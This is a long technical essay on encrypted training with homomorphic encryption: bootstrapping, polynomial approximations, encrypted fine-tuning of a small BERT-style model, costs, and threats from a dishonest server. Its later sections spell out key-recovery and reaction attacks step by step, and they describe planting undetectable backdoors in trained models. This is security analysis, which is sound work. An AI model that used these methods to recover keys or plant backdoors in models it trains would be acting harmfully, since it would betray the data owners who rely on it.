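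Pirillo and Colombo describe the standard solution, which replaces the remainder with a sine wave that repeats every q₀. Adding a multiple of q₀ doesn't change the wave's value, and near zero the wave is almost a straight line. For example, if q₀ is 1,000 and the message 12 has turned into 3,012, then (1000/2π) × sin(2π × 3012/1000) is 11.99. The server evaluates a polynomial that approximates the sine. Because the remainder applies to the message polynomial's coefficients, not the numbers in the slots, the server has to move the coefficients into slots first and back afterwards. The sparse secret keys from section 2 reduce the computation because they keep I small, so the polynomial only has to approximate a shorter stretch of the wave.

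Bootstrapping itself uses levels. In its smallest configuration, Pirillo and Colombo's system *ReBoot* gives a ciphertext 24 levels, and bootstrapping takes 16 of them. That leaves eight for training, enough for two of the logistic-regression steps above. More levels would make bootstrapping less frequent, but they require a larger modulus, which makes the encryption easier to break unless N also grows. *ReBoot* doubles N from 65,536 to 131,072 when it goes from 24 levels to 27 and raises the precision. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi note in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) that bootstrapping is often the main bottleneck even for prediction with language models.

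Gentry's bootstrapping, described in section 1, reduces the error in a ciphertext, but CKKS bootstrapping restores levels without reducing the error and adds a little of its own. Pirillo and Colombo tracked how many bits of the encrypted weights matched the weights from the same training done without encryption. The number of matching bits dropped sharply after the first bootstrap and then levelled off, but the two training runs had identical accuracy.

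### Where the polynomial fails

The polynomial approximates the sigmoid well near zero but poorly further out. The sigmoid keeps rising towards 1, whereas the polynomial peaks at z = 2 and then falls. At z = 8 the sigmoid is 0.9997 and the polynomial is about −8.2, which is not a valid probability.

Suppose training has brought the weights to (2, 3), so our patient has z = 8. The prediction is nearly perfect, and the weights should barely change. But the polynomial gives an error of 9.2, so the server raises the weights to about (2.9, 4.8), which raises z to 12.6. On the next pass, the polynomial gives an error of −38, and z jumps to 32. The weights soon become meaningless, but the server continues training because it has only ciphertexts and can't detect the problem.

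A longer Taylor series does not help, because the series for the sigmoid converges only for z between −π and π. At z = 8, the version with terms up to z⁷, which Cheon and colleagues tested, gives −382. Designers therefore fit a polynomial to a whole interval. Crockett, for example, uses the cubic with the smallest squared error over a chosen range. To support this approach, Chialva and Dooms (2018), in *Conditionals in Homomorphic Encryption, and Machine Learning Applications*, cite the theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as one likes. But a wider interval generally needs a higher degree, and therefore more levels.

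The designer also has to choose the interval before training, without knowing how large the values will get. Lee and colleagues measured the inputs to softmax, which extends the sigmoid to more than two classes by turning a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. During training on a dataset of handwritten digits, the largest input grew from 0.38 to over 100. An earlier encrypted system could not cover even the range from −8 to 8.

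Lee and colleagues' softmax approximation covers inputs from −128 to 128. It builds on an existing technique that squeezes large inputs into a small interval with a chain of low-degree polynomials, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the range. Used directly, the technique distorts softmax. The scores (8, 10, 13) should give probabilities of 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946, but cutting each score off at 8 makes all three equal, so each class gets a probability of one third. Lee and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting an approximate maximum from every score, which gives about (−5, −3, 0). These scores have the same softmax and fit in the interval.

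Another homomorphic scheme, TFHE, needs no approximations. It encrypts individual bits and evaluates logic gates on them, so a server can build exact comparisons and lookup tables. In *Training Encrypted Neural Networks on Encrypted Data with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Colombo, Falcetta and Roveri (2024) construct adders and multipliers from these gates and train small networks with whole-number weights. But TFHE does not pack many numbers into a ciphertext, which makes it far too slow for networks of a practical size.

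### Networks with more than one layer

In a neural network, each layer's output is the next layer's input. The server finds the gradients by backpropagation, computing the error at the output and then working back through the network. At each layer, it multiplies the error by that layer's weights to find how much each unit in the layer below contributed, and then by the slope of that unit's activation function. The gradient for a weight is the product of the input to that weight and the error of the unit it leads to.

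Each of these is a multiplication of two ciphertexts. *ReBoot* uses the activation function z² + z, which uses one level and has the simple slope 2z + 1. Its packing also reduces the computation needed for the gradients. If a layer's two inputs are (u₁, u₂) and the errors of its two units are (d₁, d₂), the server arranges the inputs as (u₁, u₂, u₁, u₂) and the errors as (d₁, d₁, d₂, d₂). One multiplication then gives the gradients for all four weights.

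The levels still add up, because a chain of multiplications runs from the input to the output and back to the first layer. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) describes encrypted training of deep networks as "largely underexplored", mainly because of the computation and memory it takes.

Pirillo and Colombo shorten the chain with local error signals. They attach a small classifier to each hidden layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's output alone. The error travels back only through the classifier and its layer, so updating the first layer doesn't require an error from the far end of the network.

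By their formulas, each hidden layer adds about 2.5 levels on the way forward and, with ordinary backpropagation, about another 2.5 on the way back. Local errors remove most of the backward levels. The reduction is small for shallow networks, with three hidden layers needing 13 levels per step instead of 16, but ten hidden layers would need 31 instead of 53. The disadvantage is that each layer is trained to improve its own classifier rather than the network's final answer, though Pirillo and Colombo report accuracy comparable to ordinary training.

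Colombo and colleagues use a different shortcut, direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through a fixed matrix of random numbers. They chose it mainly because their networks use whole numbers of limited size, which can overflow when an error passes through many layers.

### Asking the client to refresh the ciphertexts

*ReBoot* is non-interactive, so the hospital can upload its data and disconnect until the model is ready. In other designs, the client refreshes the weights. When they run out of levels, the server sends them to the client, which decrypts and re-encrypts them and sends them back. Pirillo and Colombo describe a CKKS protocol of this kind by Mihara and colleagues, in which the client also rearranges the numbers between slots. They also put *Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data with TFHE* (2024) in this category, with a refresh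 after every mini-batch. That paper uses four-bit weights and gradients.

Having the client decrypt and re-encrypt the weights is much easier for the server than bootstrapping. In CKKS, this restores only the levels. The error already in the weights stays, because the client cannot separate it from the message, and encrypting again adds a little more. Re-encryption also lets the client check the weights for problems during training. The proof of secrecy in section 2 required that the client never send back anything it had computed with the secret key. Re-encryption breaks that rule, but it is safe against an honest-but-curious server, which receives only fresh ciphertexts that it cannot tell apart from encryptions of zeros.

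Pirillo and Colombo object that the constant exchange makes the approach unsuitable for a cloud service. This seems right for a client that outsourced the training because it has few computers and little expertise, since it would have to keep a reliable machine running throughout the training. The objection is less obviously right for a client with a decent server and a good connection.

### Training blind

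An engineer training an ordinary model looks at the data, watches the loss, stops when it no longer falls, and compares several versions. In encrypted training, the server cannot do any of these directly.

The client has to clean the data before encrypting it. *Privacy-Preserving Logistic Regression Training on Large Datasets* (2024) requires features between 0 and 1 and labels of −1 or +1 before the data reach the server. One mistake can ruin the training. If the hospital forgot to scale the second measurement and sent (1, 200), the weights (0.1, 0.2) would give z = 40.1, and the polynomial would return about −1,333. The provider can supply software that scales every column automatically, but the provider cannot notice that a clinic has entered patients' weights in pounds, or that half the labels in one file are reversed. A client without expertise is likely to miss these errors.

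Chialva and Dooms explain why the other tasks are difficult too. They start from a theorem that a program can compute anything computable by combining smaller programs in three ways: running one after another, choosing between two according to a condition, and repeating one until a condition holds. The last two require knowing whether the condition holds, but the server cannot read the result of a comparison, as section 1 explained.

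The server cannot see whether a condition on encrypted data holds, but it can partly work around this. Let c be an encrypted 1 if the condition holds and an encrypted 0 if it does not. The server computes both alternatives, A and B, and combines them as c × A + (1 − c) × B, which gives A if the condition holds and B if it does not. The server saves no work by choosing this way, and a loop has to run for its maximum number of rounds.

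This affects when to stop training. Crockett fixes the number of steps in advance, because convergence is hard to detect under encryption and usually takes too much computation to reach. Stopping too early leaves the model worse than it could be, while running too long makes the client pay for useless steps and may lead the model to memorise its training records. In principle, the server could use the trick above to freeze the weights once the loss on some held-out records stops falling, but it would still have to run all the remaining steps.

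The alternative is to involve the client a little, as Lee and colleagues do with the stop signal described in section 2. The client sends the signal after a fixed number of passes without improvement.

Comparing models is harder. The learning rate, mini-batch size and number of passes over the data all affect the result, and engineers usually find good values by trying several. Colombo and colleagues designed a way for the server to compare the resulting models without decryption. The server trains one model for each combination on a list and computes each model's encrypted accuracy on held-out records. Using TFHE's exact comparisons, it finds the encrypted position of the highest accuracy and turns it into a row of encrypted bits, with a 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. It then applies a selection like the one above to every weight of every model. The output is the best model, and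 the server does not know which one won.

However, the server has to train every candidate in full, whereas an engineer would abandon the bad ones early. The provider can shorten the list by first training on unencrypted public data, since the arithmetic is nearly the same with and without encryption. In one of Colombo and colleagues' tests, encrypted and ordinary training produced identical weights. But the best settings for public data may not be the best for the hospital's patients. If none of the candidates is good, the server will still return the best of them, and only the client can discover the problem, by decrypting and testing the model.

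## What can be trained this way today, and at what cost?

Encrypted training works today for small models. Researchers have trained logistic regressions, small neural networks and the last layer of larger networks on encrypted data. In the most ambitious experiments, they have fine-tuned a two-layer language model. Fine-tuning that model on about 3,700 short examples would take more than a week on a high-end graphics processor (GPU), compared with seconds without encryption.

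### From one batch to small networks

In 2019, Nandakumar and colleagues tested encrypted training on a network of 2,778 weights for reading tiny images of digits. One mini-batch of 60 images took 9 hours and 24 minutes on a single processor thread, and 40 minutes on 30 threads. Their unencrypted version trained on 50,000 mini-batches (50 passes through 60,000 images). Encrypted training on that many would take almost four years at 40 minutes each.

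These timings also come from a test setting too weak to be secure. At a stronger setting, with about 80 bits of security, the computation for one unit in the first layer took 919 seconds instead of 14. Each ciphertext can then hold 1,800 images instead of 60, so much larger mini-batches would make up most of the difference.

Later researchers reduced different parts of this overhead. Pirillo and Colombo describe Glyph, a 2020 system by Lou and colleagues that switches ciphertexts between two homomorphic schemes, one for fast arithmetic and the other, TFHE, for activation functions. *HE-SecureNet* (Schneider, Wang and Yalame, 2025) also combines schemes. It trains convolutional networks, common in image recognition, in half the time Glyph needs on the same kind of handwritten digits. On a breast cancer dataset, it was 5.2 times faster and 33% more accurate than two existing software packages.

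Pirillo and Colombo report that their system, *ReBoot*, trains up to 8.83 times faster than earlier encrypted systems. Its best accuracy gain over encrypted logistic regression was 3.27%. A hospital with a table of ages and blood results should probably try logistic regression first, since it needs far less computation and a neural network would add a few points of accuracy at most.

These speedups are relative to other encrypted systems, so they do not show how much slower encrypted training is than ordinary training. The most practical approach so far is HETAL, in which the server trains only a final layer on top of a public pretrained model. Lee and colleagues trained this layer in under an hour on each of five benchmark datasets. But the pretrained model is not updated on the client's data, so the method is limited to tasks for which the model's existing features are good enough.

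### Rebuilding a language model for encryption

To adapt more than the last layer, Rho and colleagues fine-tuned a small model in the style of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The model is a transformer that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 768 numbers. It has two layers, compared with 12 in the standard version of BERT, and was trained on texts of 128 tokens.

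Each layer has an attention step, which passes information between tokens. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with every token's key to get a set of weights, then uses those weights to sum the values. The comparison usually multiplies the query and key and applies softmax, which requires exponentials, a maximum and a division, none of which are polynomials.

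Rho and colleagues replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which makes the weight depend on the distance between query and key:

weight = exp(−‖query − key‖² / (2√n))

where n is the length of the lists. Suppose n is 4, so the divisor is 4, and the squared distances from a query to two keys are 1 and 8. The weights are then 0.78 and 0.14. They do not have to add up to 1, so the server needs no division. The exponent is never positive, so the result always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it much easier to approximate. One approximation is (1 + x/2ᵏ) raised to the power 2ᵏ, which the server computes by squaring k times. On the same GPU, the softmax method from HETAL took 8.99 seconds for one layer's attention weights, and the Gaussian kernel took 1.44.

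LoRA saved more time than the kernel. It trains two thin matrices with 3,072 entries in total instead of a large weight matrix with 768 × 768, or about 590,000. Its main benefit in ordinary training is lower memory use, but under encryption it saves time because the large matrix stays unencrypted, and multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers is much faster than multiplying two ciphertexts. For matrices of the same size, Rho and colleagues measured 0.275 seconds with one matrix encrypted and 1.259 seconds with both encrypted.

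LoRA also speeds up the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer here, a version of the common AdamW method, divides each change by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which is also awkward to approximate. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA cut the number of ciphertexts holding the weights from 368 to 15, and the optimizer's time per step from 253 seconds to 10. The whole training step on one text fell from 424 seconds to 77 with LoRA, and to 61 with LoRA and the Gaussian kernel together.

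### FELID

Zhang and colleagues kept this design for *FELID*, reworked the encrypted arithmetic underneath, and trained on batches of 16 texts. They also tried a second kernel, named after the statistician Epanechnikov, which is simpler still:

weight = max(0, 1 − ‖query − key‖² / (2η²))

where η is a fixed scale. If 2η² is 4, squared distances of 1 and 8 give weights of 0.75 and 0, so distant tokens drop out completely.

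The way *FELID* arranges numbers in the ciphertexts reduces the computation most. A text can be represented as a table with a row for each token and 768 columns. Multiplying this table by a weight matrix makes each new column a weighted sum of old columns. Rho and colleagues pack the table row by row, so the numbers that the server must add together sit in different slots of one ciphertext, and the server has to align them with slow rotations. *FELID* packs it column by column, with the 16 texts interleaved, so the server can multiply entire columns by their weights and add them with few rotations. For one layer's queries, keys and values, the number of rotations per batch falls from 102,480 to 480, and the multiplication uses one level instead of three.

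*FELID* also uses bootstrapping to compute a function while restoring a ciphertext's levels. In section 3, the server restored the levels by evaluating a sine wave, from which it recovered the original message. Functional bootstrapping uses a different polynomial at the end and recovers a chosen function of the message instead. For example, the server can get a fresh encryption of the activation function's output in one step, instead of computing the activation and then bootstrapping. Zhang and colleagues found that this cut the time for one layer's activation from 17.4 seconds to 4.0.

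Together these changes reduced the time for a batch of 16 from 5,238 seconds to 650.6, a factor of eight. The 5,238 seconds comes from Zhang and colleagues' re-run of the earlier method and is not the time Rho and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues used an open-source library, PhantomFHE, because the original library, HEaaN, is proprietary.

| Method | Hardware and library | Seconds per text |
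|---|---|---|
| Rho and colleagues, as published | One Nvidia RTX 4090, HEaaN | 61.0 |
| The same method, re-run by Zhang and colleagues | One Nvidia H200, PhantomFHE | 327.4 |
| *FELID* | One Nvidia H200, PhantomFHE | 40.7 |

The re-run compares the algorithms fairly, since both use the same machine and software. For someone who wants a model trained, though, the improvement over the best published time is a factor of 1.5, on a far more expensive GPU.

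### How good are the resulting models?

Both teams tested their models on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. One task, MRPC, is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of claimed paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the unencrypted model, fully fine-tuned with softmax, scored 0.833. Their encrypted models scored 0.826 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.832 with the Epanechnikov kernel.

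The MRPC test is too easy for this apparent success to show much about encryption. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "yes" finds all the real ones and is right two thirds of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1), or about 0.80. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the encrypted and unencrypted models all got about 60% right, where guessing gets about 50%. A two-layer model has learned so little in either case that encryption has little accuracy to reduce.

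The more informative results come from tasks that the small model can do. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, Rho and colleagues measured 89.9% accuracy for the ordinary model and 81.9% for the encrypted one, so the error rate rose from about 10% to 18%. They describe the overall loss of accuracy as minimal, which seems generous for this task. Some of the loss comes from the simplified design, since the same LoRA and kernel model reached 85.7% without encryption. The comparison also slightly favors the unencrypted models, because Rho and colleagues kept the best of ten runs for each unencrypted score.

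On STS-B, which tests how well a model rates the similarity of two sentences, *FELID*'s scores under encryption were 0.816 and 0.782, against 0.842 for the ordinary model, where 1 is perfect agreement with human ratings. The Epanechnikov kernel scored 0.827 when Zhang and colleagues trained it with LoRA unencrypted, so the encrypted arithmetic probably caused most of its drop in score.

One encrypted pass through MRPC took Rho and colleagues 7.1 hours on eight GPUs, and one through SST-2 took 130 hours. Zhang and colleagues report encrypted scores after five passes but give no total run time. At their measured speed, five passes through all three of their tasks would take about four weeks per kernel on one GPU. That is possible, but a log of the runs would make it much easier to judge whether every step took place under encryption.

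### The cost of a full run

MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs, which makes about 230 batches of 16. The rest is multiplication:

230 batches × 650.6 seconds ≈ 41.6 hours per pass

41.6 hours × 5 passes ≈ 208 hours, or 8.7 days

Rho and colleagues' eight GPUs would finish five passes in about a day and a half.

Zhang and colleagues don't time the same job without encryption, but the time can be estimated from a preparatory step in which they trained the model on unencrypted text to adapt it to its new kernel. That took 30 to 60 minutes for 500,000 steps, or 4 to 7 milliseconds per step. At that speed, the 1,150 steps of the MRPC job would take 4 to 8 seconds, so encrypted training is roughly 100,000 times slower. The ratio is approximate because the preparatory steps also compare the model with the original BERT. It is at the upper end of the estimate that Nandakumar and colleagues gave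 in 2019. Models have grown and the hardware has changed since then, but the slowdown relative to ordinary training is still about as large.

Zhang and colleagues argue that testing two layers is enough because training time grows in proportion to the number of layers. If they are right, BERT's standard 12 layers would take about an hour per batch and seven weeks for the MRPC job.

Current language models are also wider, using longer lists of numbers for each token. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Bootstrapping takes about 60% of *FELID*'s time, and the number of ciphertexts to bootstrap grows with both layers and width. If the rest of the work grew at the same rate, the same job would take about 21 times as long, or six months on one GPU. The matrix multiplications grow faster, so the actual time would be longer.

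Pretraining is even further from practical. *FELID* processes 16 texts of 128 tokens in 650.6 seconds, or about three tokens per second. At that rate, one GPU would need about 10,000 years to train a two-layer model on one trillion tokens, a modest amount for pretraining a language model today.

A data owner willing to take part in the training can work with larger models. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) applies an interactive protocol to Llama-3.2-1B. Remote machines do the heavy computation with the original weights on encrypted data and gradients, while the data owner directs the training from an ordinary computer without an expensive GPU. The paper reports that the training converges with numbers rounded as the encryption requires, and it measures the speed of the encrypted operations on GPUs. The owner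 has to stay involved throughout, as in the re-encryption designs in section 3.

### What could close the gap

Better software is the most immediate way to speed up encrypted training. The table above shows the same algorithm running 5.4 times slower with PhantomFHE than with HEaaN, even though PhantomFHE had the better GPU. HEaaN multiplies two ciphertexts in 0.6 milliseconds, and PhantomFHE takes 3.13. If a faster library sped up *FELID* by the same factor, the MRPC job would take about 1.6 days instead of 8.7. Nobody has reported doing this, and the gain might be smaller because *FELID* uses a different mix of operations.

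Larger batches reduce the time per text only a little. In *FELID*, it falls from 45 seconds in batches of 4 to 37 seconds in batches of 64. Adding GPUs shortens the wait but does not reduce the computing the client pays for.

Google is developing HEIR, a compiler that makes encrypted programs easier to write by translating ordinary programs into ones that run on ciphertexts. Kun (2026), one of its developers, reports in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that a small network that detects credit card fraud takes about 2 seconds per prediction on one processor thread, about 4,000 times slower than the 0.5 milliseconds it takes unencrypted. That time excludes data transfer and setting up each user's keys, and the model is small enough to need no bootstrapping. A larger model that recognises a spoken trigger word takes 20 minutes.

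GPUs greatly improve these figures. Kun reports that a recommendation model that takes 5 minutes to run under encryption on one processor thread takes about half a second on a GPU. The GPU time is still 50 times slower than the unencrypted version, which ran on an ordinary processor and would presumably also be faster on a GPU.

HEIR's examples all use models already trained on readable data, so they are evidence about prediction rather than training. The same is true of encrypted chatbots, in which the server answers questions it cannot read. Even prediction is hard, and in their 2026 tutorial on language models, Lim and colleagues judge that existing encrypted systems "remain far from practical deployment".

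The system by Rho and colleagues runs both prediction and training on the same model, so the two can be compared directly. A prediction takes 26.5 seconds, and a training step on one text takes 61 seconds, only 2.3 times as long. Training takes far longer overall because the MRPC job needs more than 18,000 of these steps before the model is ready to use, whereas answering one question takes a single prediction.

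Dedicated hardware might make the biggest difference. Kun considers FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire for a particular task) and ASICs (chips built for only one task) even more promising than GPUs, though this is an expectation, not a measured training time. A chip 1,000 times faster than *FELID*'s GPU would cut the MRPC job from 8.7 days to about 12 minutes. Many hospitals would accept that for a small model, but training would still be about 100 times slower than on readable data, and the same factor would apply to every larger model.

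## What if the server does not follow the protocol?

A dishonest server can return the wrong model and can sometimes work out the secret key from what the client does with the results. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi explain in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that the property that lets a server compute on ciphertexts also lets it tamper with them. So nearly every system assumes an honest-but-curious server.

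### Changing a number without reading it

In section 3's toy cipher, the ciphertext (31, 93) holds the value 1 and decrypts to 1.2 because of a small error. If the server adds 10 to the second part, it gets (31, 103), which is (31, 6) modulo 97 and decrypts to 2.2, so the server has added 1 to a number it cannot see. In the same way, it could turn each encrypted label y into 1 − y, so that patients who came back count as patients who did not.

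A provider is more likely to cheat by doing less work than the client pays for. The paraphrase job in section 4 would take 8.7 days on one GPU. A provider could make one pass over the data instead of five, or leave out half the records. It could even train a model on public text in a few seconds, encrypt the weights with the client's public key, and return them. The client can't tell from the ciphertexts, because an encryption of the wrong weights looks like an encryption of the right ones.

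Testing the model on held-back records, as the client does in *HETAL*, would expose reversed labels immediately. Smaller drops in performance are harder to notice because the client does not know how well an honestly trained model would have done. On the paraphrase task, always answering "yes" scores almost as well as *FELID*'s encrypted models, so a provider could do almost no training and return a model that scores only slightly worse than an honestly trained one.

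### Publishing the model can reveal the key

Even if the server does its work correctly, the client can give away the key by sharing what it decrypts, as Li and Micciancio (2021) showed for CKKS in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*.

Decrypting a CKKS ciphertext (a, b) gives d = b − a·s, the message plus the error e. Suppose the client publishes d. The server still has a and b, so the only unknown in the equation is the key s:

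a·s = b − d (mod q)

s = a⁻¹·(b − d) (mod q)

Here a⁻¹ is the inverse of a, which gives 1 when multiplied by a. In the toy cipher, the client publishes 1.2, and the server multiplies it by the scaling factor of 10 to get d = 12. So 31·s is 93 − 12 = 81 modulo 97. The inverse of 31 is 72, because 31 × 72 = 2,232, which leaves 1 after division by 97. Multiplying 81 by 72 gives 5,832, which leaves 12 after division by 97, so the secret key s is 12.

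If the client published the message without its error, the server would know only a·s + e, and recovering s from that is the hard problem the encryption relies on. CKKS mixes the error into the result, so when the server subtracts the result, it removes the error too.

With real parameters, one ciphertext is usually enough. Because the client publishes decoded numbers, the server has to encode them again, which recovers d exactly if the rounding errors stay below one half. Li and Micciancio tested this attack on the main open-source libraries, using polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and more than 256 bits of estimated security. With most settings they recovered the key in all 100 runs, and each run took between a few seconds and a minute. The exceptions involved unusually large values.

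This does not contradict the security proof in section 2, because the adversary in the IND-CPA game never sees a decryption. CKKS fails a stricter game proposed by Li and Micciancio, IND-CPAᴰ, in which the adversary can also ask for decryptions of results it should already know.

A hospital that decrypts its model and keeps it to itself is safe from this attack. But it might naturally then upload the decrypted model to the same provider, so that predictions run at normal speed. The provider, which still has the encrypted weights, could use both versions to solve for the key and decrypt every patient record the hospital ever encrypted under it. Publishing the weights alongside a research paper would have the same effect. Putting a finished model on a cloud server is routine, although *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the developers of the open-source library OpenFHE, describes the vulnerable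 uses as "some special practical applications".

The danger depends on how much the hospital releases. Li and Micciancio's attack used the full-precision contents of every slot in a ciphertext. A table of 40 coefficients rounded to three decimals gives the provider far less information than a file with all the weights of a fine-tuned language model. Li and Micciancio suggest rounding as a possible repair. If the rounded number always matches the rounded result of an error-free computation, it reveals nothing about the error, but the client has to work out in advance how much rounding that takes.

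### Hiding the error under noise

The usual fix is for the client to add random noise to the decrypted numbers before releasing them. Li, Micciancio and colleagues worked out how much noise makes this provably safe in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*. Here differential privacy limits what the output reveals about the error instead of about a person's record.

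Suppose the error in a coefficient lies between −1,000 and 1,000, and the client adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one million. Any two possible errors differ by at most 2,000, so seeing the noisy value improves the server's chance of telling them apart by less than 0.1 percentage points. But a ciphertext has tens of thousands of coefficients and every release leaks a little more, so the noise has to be larger. Noise 1,000 times the size of the error removes about ten bits of precision. According to the abstract of a talk listed on Meetup, provably safe amounts of noise often leave too little precision for applications.

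Developers therefore have a strong incentive to add less noise. OpenFHE sized its noise for the average case, in which the errors of different ciphertexts are independent and partly cancel. Adding 10,000 independent ciphertexts makes the error about 100 times larger, but adding one ciphertext to itself 10,000 times makes it 10,000 times larger. An attacker who can choose the computation will choose the second. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues used this method to recover the secret key from OpenFHE with a single shared decryption (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*). In encrypted training the provider usually writes the program, so it could choose such a computation.

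Repeated decryption is another weakness. If the client decrypts the same ciphertext 10,000 times with fresh noise, the server can average the results and reduce the noise by a factor of 100. Li and Micciancio suggested computing the noise from the ciphertext so that it is the same every time, but Guo and colleagues found a way to bypass this defense too.

The current advice is to choose the noise for the specific computation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) says that anyone who releases CKKS decryptions to a party that also sees the ciphertexts should follow OpenFHE's guidance for the exact computation and number of decryptions. This means running the computation once to measure the error, then generating a fresh key pair for the real run. The paper's own demonstrations use the default mode, and it claims no such protection for them. *HE-OFT*, a system for fine-tuning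 across several organisations, adds noise only eight times as large as the error in a fresh ciphertext. Its library uses that value in tests, and according to the paper, repeated queries could still lead to key recovery.

Schemes with exact results remove the error during decryption, but the proof that this makes them immune assumes that decryption practically never fails, and most fast implementations allow occasional failures. Cheon, Choe and colleagues, in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, used such failures to recover a key from OpenFHE's default version of BFV, an exact scheme. They also attacked TFHE-rs, Zama's library for the TFHE scheme. With its default settings, about one in 2⁴⁰ bootstraps fails, and the attack needs about 256 failures. One processor thread would take roughly 300 years to produce each failure, so they simulated the failures. A provider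 with a million cores could produce all 256 in about a month.

### When the client reacts to a bad result

A malicious server could craft a ciphertext instead of computing it honestly. For example, it could return the pair (−Δ, 0) as the trained model, where Δ is the scaling factor. This decrypts to 0 + Δ·s, the secret key s at the same scale as an ordinary message, so noise sized to hide a small error would not hide the key. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) demonstrated a similar attack on BFV in Microsoft's SEAL library, where decrypting one crafted ciphertext revealed the whole key.

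The client does not even have to share the decrypted numbers. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, recovered the key by watching only whether the client accepts or rejects each result. Suppose the client's software checks that every number lies between −1 and 1, and asks the server to try again if one does not. The attack works as follows:

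1. The server takes the public key (a₀, b₀), which is an encryption of zero, and subtracts Δ from a₀. The new pair decrypts to Δ·s plus a small error, so it is an encryption of the secret key, whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1.
2. Using the public rotation keys, the server moves the coefficients into slots, as it does in bootstrapping.
3. It multiplies every slot but one by zero, and the remaining one by, say, 2. It then adds a fresh encryption of zero, so that no two queries look alike.
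4. If the client accepts the result, the coefficient is 0. If the client rejects it, the coefficient is 1 or −1, and one more query settles which.

Recovering a key with 65,536 coefficients took about 109,000 queries and 142 minutes of computing. For a sparse key with 128 non-zero coefficients, 1,801 queries were enough, because one query can test many slots together. The attack recovered the key in every run. It is hard to detect because the server can add a query to a genuine result.

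The stop signal in *HETAL* gives the server far too few bits for this attack if the client uses a new key for each job. Designs in which the client refreshes the weights are more exposed, because the weights may pass through the client thousands of times in one job. If the client checks the weights for problems each time and the server can see how it reacts, the server gets the signal it needs for the attack.

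### A model with a hidden switch

A provider could also return a model that passes every test but has a backdoor, a flaw that lets someone who knows a secret control the model's answers. For example, if patients with a high predicted risk of readmission received extra care, someone with the secret could get a patient that care by altering the last digits of a few blood results.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can make such a flaw undetectable.

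One kind of backdoor can be added to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a signing key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless some digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so someone who can only query the model won't see it misbehave. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

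Another backdoor construction remains hidden even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, which compute random features of the input and train only the weights on top of them. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept.

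Encryption probably does not prevent either attack. Tampering with random numbers doesn't require reading any records, and in encrypted training the server usually generates the random starting weights. The server could also prepare the signature check in plaintext, encrypt it with the public key, and attach it to the encrypted model. But the theorem about hidden random numbers does not cover LoRA fine-tuning or deep networks in which training changes every layer, so a backdoor in the starting weights might not survive training in those cases.

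The client's exposure also depends on the design. In Rho and colleagues' system, the client never sees the fine-tuned weights, so it can look for a backdoor only by querying the model. In *HETAL*, the client can inspect the final layer, but the features come from a pretrained model. If the provider supplies that model, it could plant a backdoor there before any encryption. The client could choose the random numbers itself, but it would need a way to check that the server uses them.

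### Making the server prove its work

The server can attach to its results a short proof that it ran the agreed program. It first publishes commitments, short fingerprints of its data that stop it from changing the data afterwards. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck lets the client verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms. In each round the client sends a random challenge, and a server with a wrong total will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. If the client decrypts only results that come with a valid proof, the server also can't get it to decrypt crafted ciphertexts.

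Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Sotiraki, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Dinocchio* that most proof systems are not built for the polynomial arithmetic of homomorphic encryption, so practical systems often assume an honest server. Some checks need less computation, but *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) presents attacks on some of them.

The full proofs are improving quickly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lasagne*, prove an encrypted computation of about a million additions and multiplications in 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core, compared with 2.27 and 9.26 hours for earlier systems. *Lasagne* works with the exact schemes BGV and BFV, not CKKS. Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026), in *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, consider general proofs largely impractical and handle only the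 multiplication of a matrix by a vector. In some settings their server needs only seconds.

Training is a much larger computation. In *FELID*, multiplying one batch of 16 texts by one 768 × 768 weight matrix takes about 1.2 billion multiplications. At *Lasagne*'s speed, proving that product would take five to ten days on one core. Packing, more cores and specialised matrix proofs would reduce that time, but a training step contains many such products, and the whole job has 1,150 steps.

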